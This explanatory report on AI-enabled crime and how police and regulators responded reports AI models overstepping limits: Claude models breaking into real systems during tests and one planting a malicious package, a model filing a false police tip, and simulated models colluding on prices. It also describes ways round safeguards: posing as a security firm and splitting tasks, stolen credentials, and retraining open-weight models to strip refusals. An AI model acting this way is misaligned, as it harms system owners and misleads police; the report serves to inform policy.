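In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, 2026). According to Futurism, Binance's own investigation found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The tool belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal told the *Jerusalem Post* that the only new element was that the victim had AI, and that none of the other steps needed it. North Korean hackers had used fake job offers for years. Brundage and colleagues predicted the new element in 2018, when they wrote that attackers would exploit weaknesses in the AI systems that organisations had adopted.

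The theft also shows how much estimates of losses depend on the definition of AI-enabled crime. It was worth about seven times the $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI recorded for all of 2025. Counting it would suggest that losses had soared, but a definition limited to crimes in which the offender supplied the AI would exclude it.

### Why the evidence disagrees

The sources cover different people and count different things, as the table shows.

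| Evidence | People covered | Period | What it counts | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Users of open criminal forums | November 2022 to July 2026 | Discussions | Private and skilled groups |
| AI companies' reports | Customers they caught | Mostly since August 2025 | Selected cases | Other firms' models, and models people run themselves |
| Europol | Groups under investigation in Europe | 2025 | Police intelligence, mostly not in numbers | Crimes nobody reported or solved |
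| VulnCheck's figures | Anyone who finds or exploits a flaw | Up to November 2026 | Flaws and the share exploited | Whether attackers used AI |

The forum study and the companies' reports can both be right. A single offender who extorts 17 organisations does serious harm but leaves almost no trace in a sample of 97,895 threads. Most likely, AI had made skilled, well-organised groups faster by late 2025, while small-time criminals mainly used it for spam and fraud. No comparable study of ordinary criminals covers the second half of 2026, and models have improved too quickly to assume that the earlier findings still hold.

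Better measurement would start with asking, in every serious fraud or hacking case, what AI did and whether the offender could have managed without it. Victims usually can't answer, but investigators who seize a suspect's devices often can. They would only need to examine a random sample of cases. If AI had done part of the work in 60 of 200 sampled cases, the estimated share would be 30 percent, give or take about 6 points. Repeating this each year would show a trend, which no police force can yet show.

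AI companies could help by publishing how many accounts they checked and closed for each kind of misuse, using the same categories. Tracking what criminals charge for AI-made abuse images, as Hughes and colleagues suggest, would also help, because a falling price would be a sign that safeguards had weakened. None of these measures would reveal the most careful state hackers, who may never appear in any sample.

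### Crimes by AI agents

In all the cases so far, a person decided to commit the crime. A newer worry is that AI agents acting with little direction will break the law without anyone telling them to. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, uses an existing division of AI crime into crimes with, against and by AI. He argues that criminologists have treated AI too much as a tool and should study agents as participants in society, especially when they interact with one another. Theories of crime assume human motives and may not explain how a group of machines behaves.

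Campedelli also distinguishes deviant acts, which break expectations such as a safety rule, from unlawful acts, which break a civil or regulatory rule, and criminal acts, which break the criminal law. The distinction matters because a strange act by an agent makes an alarming headline whether or not it would be a crime.

The older examples of AI-enabled crime are weak. In 2014 two Swiss artists gave a program a weekly allowance to spend on an illegal online market, where it chose items at random and bought ecstasy pills and a fake passport. Police seized the collection but brought no charges, and later returned everything except the drugs. In an American price-fixing case from 2015, online poster sellers used software to keep their prices in line, but they had agreed to do so beforehand.

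Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It covers four occasions on which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model put a malicious package into a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

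In July 2026 a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's filter marked it as spam, so it probably wasted little of anyone's time. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2026).

A person who knowingly did these things could face criminal charges. When an agent does them, it is hard to find anyone who meant to, because the testers didn't intend a break-in and a model can't stand trial. The incidents fit most easily under negligence by the companies, much as an owner may be liable for a dangerous dog. They happened in testing and internal use, where companies keep detailed records. Agents that customers run may have done similar things without anyone noticing.

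The idea that AI agents will form criminal networks or commit crimes for their own purposes is still conjecture. The nearest evidence comes from experiments, such as one cited by Campedelli in which Sara Fish and colleagues had language models set prices in a simulated market. The models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. People who did this without an agreement would usually not be breaking American competition law, so even this result is deviance rather than crime.

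## What police and regulators have prepared for AI-enabled crime, 2023 to 2026

No one yet knows how common AI-enabled crime is, but police and regulators have responded to it with forecasts, laws, technical tools, checks by AI companies, and new staff and training. Much of the new British money for AI in policing funds police use of AI, which affects criminals' use of it only indirectly.

### Forecasts

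Britain's broadest recent forecast is the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Police Emerging Science and Technology Trends Report*, from 2025. It covers seven trends over three periods, from the next year to more than ten years ahead, and considers how both police and criminals could use each technology. Choosing the topics was one of the main difficulties, so the team matched one to each of policing's seven service lines (Estlin, 2025, *Police Emerging Science and Technology Trends*). This gives every department a chapter but could miss a threat that falls between departments.

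The scientific adviser's office stresses that its trends "are not predictions". This is honest, but it makes the work hard to judge right or wrong later, and hard for a chief constable to use in setting a budget.

Europol's Innovation Lab also scans for new technologies and publishes regular reports. Interpol published an assessment of synthetic media in 2024. Its main guidance on AI, a toolkit written with the UN's crime research institute, covers how police should use the technology responsibly.

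### The Turing Institute's proposals for Britain

The main assessment of British readiness is *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025). CETaS, the security research centre of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, produced it with Lancaster University. According to the university's summary, *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage in March 2025 but was accelerating, particularly in financial crime, child abuse images, phishing and romance scams, and police lacked the tools to deal with it.

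The study included four months of interviews with people in government, industry and law enforcement. This was a sensible way to find out what police lacked, but many of the interviewees would benefit from more funding, and interviews can't show how fast a crime is growing.

The National Crime Agency (NCA), which deals with serious and organised crime, promised to "closely examine" the proposals, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*. The table lists the proposals beside their closest existing equivalents.

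| Proposal, March 2025 | Nearest measure by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI Crime Taskforce in the NCA's cyber crime unit | Police.AI's centre of expertise on criminal misuse, and the Online Crime Centre for fraud |
| A national log of criminals' use of AI | No published figures |
| A Europol working group on AI-enabled crime | An AI group that Europol leads in an EU innovation network |
| Police intelligence to guide tests of AI models | A criminal misuse team at the government's AI Security Institute, announced with the Home Office in February 2025 |

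Police.AI is a national centre with £115 million from the Home Office. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026), it will test AI products, supply approved ones to all 43 forces in England and Wales, and run a public register of the AI each force uses. It was due to open in April 2026. The announcement covers the centre's work on criminal misuse of AI in one sentence and lists no separate budget for it.

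The Online Crime Centre is closer to what the Turing researchers wanted, but it deals with online fraud in general. Markson (2026), in *Home Office and NCA to lead new online crime squad*, reports that it has £31 million and brings together police, intelligence agencies, banks, phone networks and technology companies. Its staff look for the accounts, websites and phone numbers that gangs depend on and shut them down in bulk. The centre is part of the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026), which has £250 million over three years.

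Shutting down accounts and phone numbers should work whether a person or a chatbot wrote the scam message, so the centre is a good investment even if the Turing forecast is wrong.

The National Crime Agency is central to these plans, but HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, found that its computer systems were not fit for purpose and significantly hindered its work, even though its workforce had grown by 21 percent in five years. A taskforce that was meant to collect data from every British force would have depended on those systems.

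### Money, posts and training in the EU

Europol's programme for 2026 to 2028, adopted in December 2025, gives a 2026 budget of €273.1 million, 16 percent more than in 2025, and adds 18 permanent-style "temporary agent" posts, for a total of 809 (Europol, 2025). None of the new posts is specifically for AI-enabled crime. Eleven come from a law on migrant smuggling and nine from the 2022 revision of Europol's powers, while a law on sharing police data removes two. Europol also asked for 41 more posts in 2026 for five projects, such as a second data centre, but none of these are among the 18.

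The Innovation Lab runs an isolated computer system, called a sandbox, where police can train AI tools on real case data. It also keeps a library of software that national forces can use for free. By mid-2025 the library held 42 tools, and forces had made 12 requests that year for help using them in operations. The Lab had launched one project in the sandbox, and its target for 2026 was two. The budget has no money for new innovation grants in 2026, only €200,000 to pay for earlier ones, although the work programme includes a commitment to maintain the grant scheme.

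These numbers are small for Europol, whose priorities for 2026 to 2029 include cyberattacks, online fraud and online child abuse as the fastest-growing crimes. But Europol mostly supports national investigations, so a cybercrime analyst paid from its ordinary budget may do more to counter AI-enabled crime than a project with "AI" in its title.

The shortfall is easiest to see in training. CEPOL, the EU's police training agency, asked member states how many officials need EU-level training in priority crime areas. Its *European Union Strategic Training Needs Assessment 2026-2029* reports a total of 170,729, up 55 percent on the previous four years and more than training providers can handle. Using digital tools and AI was the third most frequently mentioned of nine gaps that affect every kind of police work.

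The 170,729 figure is based on each government's own estimate and covers training in areas such as drug trafficking, cyberattacks and counterterrorism. It excludes the nine general gaps, so it leaves out training in digital tools and AI as a subject of its own. There is no figure for how many European officers need to learn about AI.

CEPOL also found that some countries have specialist units while others rely on a few individuals, and it recommends "two-speed" training, with basic and advanced courses. Training can't fix two other obstacles CEPOL identified: differing national laws and a lack of money to put trained officers to work.

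### Heavier sentences for using AI

Italy has gone furthest in bringing AI into general criminal law. Since October 2025 it has had what the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore calls a common aggravating circumstance, which can increase the sentence for almost any crime. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, it applies when AI was an insidious means of committing the crime or made its consequences worse. Without this condition, a fraudster could get a longer sentence just for using AI to correct his spelling.

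Italy's AI rule is a common aggravating circumstance, which can add up to a third to a sentence. Suppose a fraudster faces three years in prison and has a 2 percent chance of being caught. His expected punishment is 0.02 × 3 years, or about 22 days. The full increase would raise the sentence to four years and the expected punishment to about 29 days. Doubling the chance of catching him, with no change in the sentence, would raise the expected punishment to about 44 days. Offenders don't calculate like this, but deterrence research generally finds that the likelihood of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence.

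In the United States, Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in February 2024 that federal prosecutors would seek longer sentences when AI made a crime significantly more dangerous. They didn't need a new law because the sentencing guidelines already provided for longer sentences for fraud committed by "sophisticated means". The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a bipartisan House bill proposed in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for several kinds of fraud when the offender used AI.

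Britain relies on offences that apply whatever method the criminal uses, such as fraud and unauthorised access to a computer, except for its newer laws on sexual images. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates companies that make or use AI systems and leaves member states to punish criminals.

### What AI companies can check

A criminal who uses an online chatbot has to send every request to the company that runs it, so the company is a control point, much like a DNA supplier. It can check who opens an account, look for signs of misuse, refuse requests, close the account and tell the police. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models. That October, it said it had disrupted more than 40 rule-breaking networks since early 2024.

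These checks have known weaknesses. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic reported in 2025 told Claude that it worked for a security firm, and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Esvelt's team got past DNA suppliers in a similar way, by ordering a virus in fragments. Criminals can also steal access from a legitimate customer. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get past the safeguards on its AI image service, and obtained a court order to seize one of the group's websites.

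The larger limit is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make the model work. Anyone with a good enough computer can run a copy. The developer can't see users' requests or close their accounts, and users can retrain a copy to remove its refusals. Decision Marketing's *Alan Turing Institute calls for new AI Crime Taskforce* reports that the Turing researchers warned that criminals exploit open-weight systems with fewer guardrails. Developers can still test a model before they release it and remove dangerous material from its training data, but they can't recall it afterwards, just as the State Department couldn't recall the Liberator files.

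Monitoring is therefore worth less than the number of closed accounts suggests. Suppose 100 fraudsters use a company's chatbot and the company catches 60. If 45 of the 60 switch to an open model that does the job 80 percent as well, the fraudsters keep

40 + 0.8 × 45 = 76

percent of their original capacity. The company has closed 60 accounts but reduced fraud by only 24 percent, and that will shrink as open models improve. Monitoring is worth most for crimes that need the very best model, such as finding new software flaws, and least for writing romance scams.

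### Which reports to the police are compulsory

| What a company notices | Where | Who must hear about it | Legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent child abuse images | United States | The national clearing house for such images | Yes, but no duty to search for them |
| A suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety | EU, for services that host users' content | Police, or Europol if the country is unclear | Yes |
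| A serious incident involving one of the most powerful models | EU | The Commission's AI Office | Yes |
| A "critical safety incident" involving one of the most powerful models | California | The state's emergency services office | Yes |
| Fraud, hacking or most other crimes planned with a chatbot | United States and EU | Nobody in particular | No |

The duties on the most powerful models are aimed at disasters, and an ordinary fraud would fall well below their thresholds. The EU's duty to report threats to life, set by the Digital Services Act, clearly covers social networks but may not cover private conversations with a chatbot. Between August 2023 and mid-December 2024, Europol received 664 notifications from online services, about 40 a month, mostly at night or at weekends. Its staff handled them by hand, and the Commission has given it €1.24 million to start automating the work.

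Companies otherwise decide for themselves whether to report users to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI closed a Canadian user's account over violent messages but judged that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police. In February 2026 that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later said it had changed its criteria for referring cases.

The shooting is a strong argument for a legal threshold for reporting, which would at least be public and the same for every company, but it doesn't show where that threshold should be. If one in 10,000 violent conversations comes from someone who will act on it, a duty to report them all would send police 9,999 false leads for each real one, including the private fantasies of thousands of people who had done nothing.

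### Exercises and joint operations

CISA, the American infrastructure security agency, held its first exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. The exercise mostly concerned attacks on AI systems, not crimes committed with them. In January 2025, CISA published a guide on how companies and agencies should share information about AI security incidents. Sharing is voluntary.

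Danish police led Operation Cumberland with Europol's support. The main suspect ran a website where people paid a small sum to see AI-made child abuse images. By the end of February 2025, police in 19 countries had identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. Europol said the case was especially difficult because some countries had no law on such images. This held investigators up more than any lack of AI skills. They already had the contacts they needed, because countries routinely run joint operations against child abuse.

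Britain's National Crime Agency reports that its work with banks against fraud, which was not specific to AI, produced more than 100 packages of financial intelligence for investigators in a year and led banks to tighten their controls. It doesn't say how many arrests followed or how much money was recovered. At the same time, the agency was piloting the Online Crime Centre with the Home Office and the City of London Police.

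### Police forces' own trouble with AI

Police have struggled to use AI safely themselves. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police admitted that Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, had added a football match that never took place to an intelligence report. The force had used the report to support a ban on Israeli fans attending a match in Birmingham.

*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes a worse case. An officer gave Copilot the transcript of an interview with a victim of violence and asked it for a victim statement, the document in which victims tell a court how a crime affected them. He told it the goal was "to achieve the highest sentence and the most tear‑jerking" statement. The sentencing judge recognised the result as rhetoric and relied only on a few facts the victim had given, such as the attacker's wearing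 a balaclava. In September 2026 the Court of Appeal left the 44-month sentence in place but called the officer's conduct "deplorable".

The barristers Dolan and Hill think the real fault was the officer's corruption of the evidence, and that AI was only the means. They are right that he could have written the same statement by hand, but AI made it much quicker, and he is under investigation over other cases.

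In October the police watchdog was investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases (TechSpot, *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions*, 2026). Weeks earlier, the county's policing boss had called AI a "global threat" while saying that the cash-strapped force had no choice but to use it (Bisknell, *Derbyshire Policing boss warns of the "global threat" from AI*, 2026). By 24 October, forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements (Thorne, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, 2026). Police.AI had been due to open six months earlier.

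Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that such failures are built into the way public bodies check AI. Existing guidance developed around tools that do one job. A face-matching system either picks the right person or it doesn't, so testers can run 10,000 pairs of photographs through it, count the mistakes and see whether they fall more often on one ethnic group. Developers have to do most of this testing anyway to build the tool.

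A general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose. A witness interview, for example, can be summarised well in many ways, and a bad summary may contain no false sentence but leave out the witness's doubt about the time. Testers can't calculate one error rate for that kind of task. Bias is also harder to measure, because the output is prose instead of a yes or no. The chatbot will explain its answer fluently if asked, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. An officer can also put it to a new use just by typing a request, and no longer needs a developer, a budget or anyone's approval.

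Police guidance relies on two main protections, expert evaluation and a "human in the loop" who checks each output. Relins and Birks think neither works as intended, because experts can't test an unlimited range of uses and a busy officer will struggle to spot an error in persuasive text without redoing the work. In the victim statement case, the human in the loop had asked for the distortion, and the judge caught it.

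They recommend separate rules for narrow and general-purpose tools, a preference for the simplest tool that will do the job, an independent national body to test AI for police, and a pause on operational use of general-purpose AI until there is enough evidence. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often police chatbots go wrong. Police.AI could reply that it can test one task at a time, for example by having officers compare 500 AI summaries with the original interviews. That test would be well worth doing, but the results would apply only to that model, those instructions and that kind of interview, and companies replace their models every few months.

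A pause also has a drawback, because officers spend longer on paperwork without AI. The October instructions, which stopped some uses and allowed others, seem better than a full pause, provided that forces can find out how their officers are using AI.

### What has faced real crime

| Measure | Tested against real crime? |
|---|---|
| AI companies' monitoring | Yes. It has ended real campaigns, sometimes after the first break-ins had succeeded |
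| Laws on AI-made child abuse images | Yes, in prosecutions and in Operation Cumberland |
| Sharing data between banks and police | Yes, against fraud in general |
| Italy's heavier sentences | In force, but with no evidence of an effect |
| Duties to report incidents with powerful models | No, because ordinary crime falls outside them |
| Police.AI's work on criminal misuse | No results on record |
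| Forecasts and training assessments | No. They can only help through what others do with them |

Most measures used against real offenders extend older work on child abuse and fraud, or belong to companies. No comparison exists to show how much crime any of them prevented.

### The dispute over timing

People who want immediate powers and funding argue that criminals adapt faster than the state. Joe Burton, the Lancaster professor who led the Turing study, expects criminal use of AI to expand rapidly unless there is a serious response. Stephen Kavanagh, a former Interpol executive director, says in WiredGov's *Police.AI*, "Criminal threats have moved on, and we haven't". Their best evidence is how slowly the state moves. Britain took more than six years to outlaw the sharing of sexual deepfakes, and the NCA can't replace its computer systems in the middle of an emergency.

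Bowers and Johnson add quantum computing as an example in which waiting can't work. Quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects today's secrets, and a hostile state or a gang can copy encrypted data now and read it later, so the harm would appear years after the theft. They also thought that the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed at an AI safety summit in 2023, should have come almost five years earlier.

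Sceptics reply that urgency has often led police to focus on the wrong offence. Europol's 2023 warning about ChatGPT stressed beginners who couldn't code, although they had mostly gained little by mid-2026, and public warnings stressed cloned voices when investment scams cost victims far more. A study of criminal forums advised police not to panic, though its data predate the newest models. The argument about misplaced focus is stronger, but it counts against creating narrow new offences more than against employing investigators and fraud teams, whom a force can reassign when a forecast turns out wrong.

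A second objection is that police will use the fear of AI-enabled crime to justify wider surveillance. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes plans for a huge increase in data sharing between forces. It also describes tools being developed with the American company Palantir that would let investigators use AI to analyse the contents of mobile phones. Police can fairly say that fraud gangs work across force boundaries and that links between cases are hard to find when databases are separate. But a seized phone also holds messages from friends and relatives who are not suspected of anything, and the tools would not be limited to AI-enabled crime.

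Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, plans to expand its use of AI, drones and facial recognition to "regain the advantage" over criminals. Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police chief warns against law updates amid substantial tech expansion* (2026) reports his warning that updated legislation could hold this back. His worry is understandable, since a badly drafted law could tie the rules to today's tools. But if the law isn't updated, the risk is that courts will set the limits in response to individual scandals, as the Court of Appeal did in September.

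Several academics want new rules as well as new tools. A March 2025 workshop held by the Turing centre and a policing research project discussed the need for regulatory reform, according to Northumbria University's *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*. Bowers and Johnson propose a checklist for any new police technology that covers its effect on crime, cost, public trust, ethics, how soon it will be obsolete and how it could backfire. They acknowledge that hard data will rarely exist for the newest tools, so a force would have to rely partly on expert opinion and panels of citizens. That would take a few months, which is short compared with the years forces have spent on some purchases.
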